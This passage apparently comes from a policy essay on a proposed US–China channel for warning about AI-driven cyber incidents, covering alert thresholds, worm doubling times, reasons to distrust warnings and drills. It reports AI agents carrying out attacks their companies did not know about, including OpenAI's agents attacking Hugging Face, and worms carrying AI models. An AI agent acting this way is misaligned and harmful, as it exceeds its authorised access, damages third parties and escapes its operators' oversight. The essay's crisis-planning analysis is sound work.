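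Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a higher bar, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. A high bar prevents many trivial messages, but it would delay a warning about a worm until the worm had done serious harm. A possible compromise is to let technical staff exchange early warnings freely and involve senior officials only above the agreed threshold. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, proposed that communication reach the leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

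### What it could carry in a fast outbreak

If the number of infected machines doubled every 1.2 hours, as it did at first with WannaCry, it would grow 32-fold while officials spent six hours translating and approving a message. The channel would be too slow to contain such a worm, so response teams or their machines would have to exchange traces directly.

It could still prevent a misunderstanding about who was responsible. Every group in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise got stuck on that question. A short message could say that the sender has found the worm on its own networks, did not release it, and isn't directing it. The message could also name the model the worm carries, describe any way of stopping the worm, and give the phone number of an engineer on duty.

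The channel might help contain a slow worm. If the worm doubled every three to six days, it would grow by only 26–59% during a two-day delay. The United States could use that time to ask Beijing to find the factory that made the vulnerable TV boxes and have it send out a security update, if the boxes can receive one. The channel links only the United States and China, so European governments would need their own way to reach Beijing.

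### Reasons to withhold or distrust a warning

A warning may reveal things the government sending it wants to keep secret, such as what its best AI models can do or how its intelligence agencies noticed the attack. It may also look like an admission of fault and lead to demands for compensation. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, but that whether it lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

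Sharing reports of unpatched flaws can be risky. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within two days, and Western officials worry that China's hackers could use them before a patch exists. The EU's 24-hour rule raises a similar concern about who in each government sees the reports, so the Cyber Resilience Act lets a CSIRT delay passing on a sensitive one. These are good reasons to keep quiet about a flaw that nobody has used, but they are much weaker once a worm is using it on thousands of machines, since anyone who captures a copy of the worm can study how it gets in.

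The government receiving a message also has reasons to doubt it. A state that launched a worm deliberately could call it an accident to delay retaliation. Even an honest government may be wrong about its own companies, because the companies may not know what their agents have done. OpenAI didn't know for more than a week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Relations could also easily sour after governments agree on the channel and before they need it. The US restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent then called Chinese models "dangerous" and said attackers were using them, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

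Governments sometimes decline each other's calls. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary.

Technical details are easier to trust than statements about intent. If Beijing sends Washington three traces and says that infected machines show all three, American responders can check this within hours by searching their own networks, but they can't check a claim that nobody in Beijing ordered the attack. So a useful warning would put the traces first and keep any explanation separate. This would also let the sender help before it has decided what to admit.

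The two governments could practise this with unannounced drills like the ones CISA could run at home. They would time how long a harmless file's traces take to reach a hospital or internet provider in the other country. A monthly test seems reasonable, since operators tested the Cold War line between Washington and Moscow every hour.
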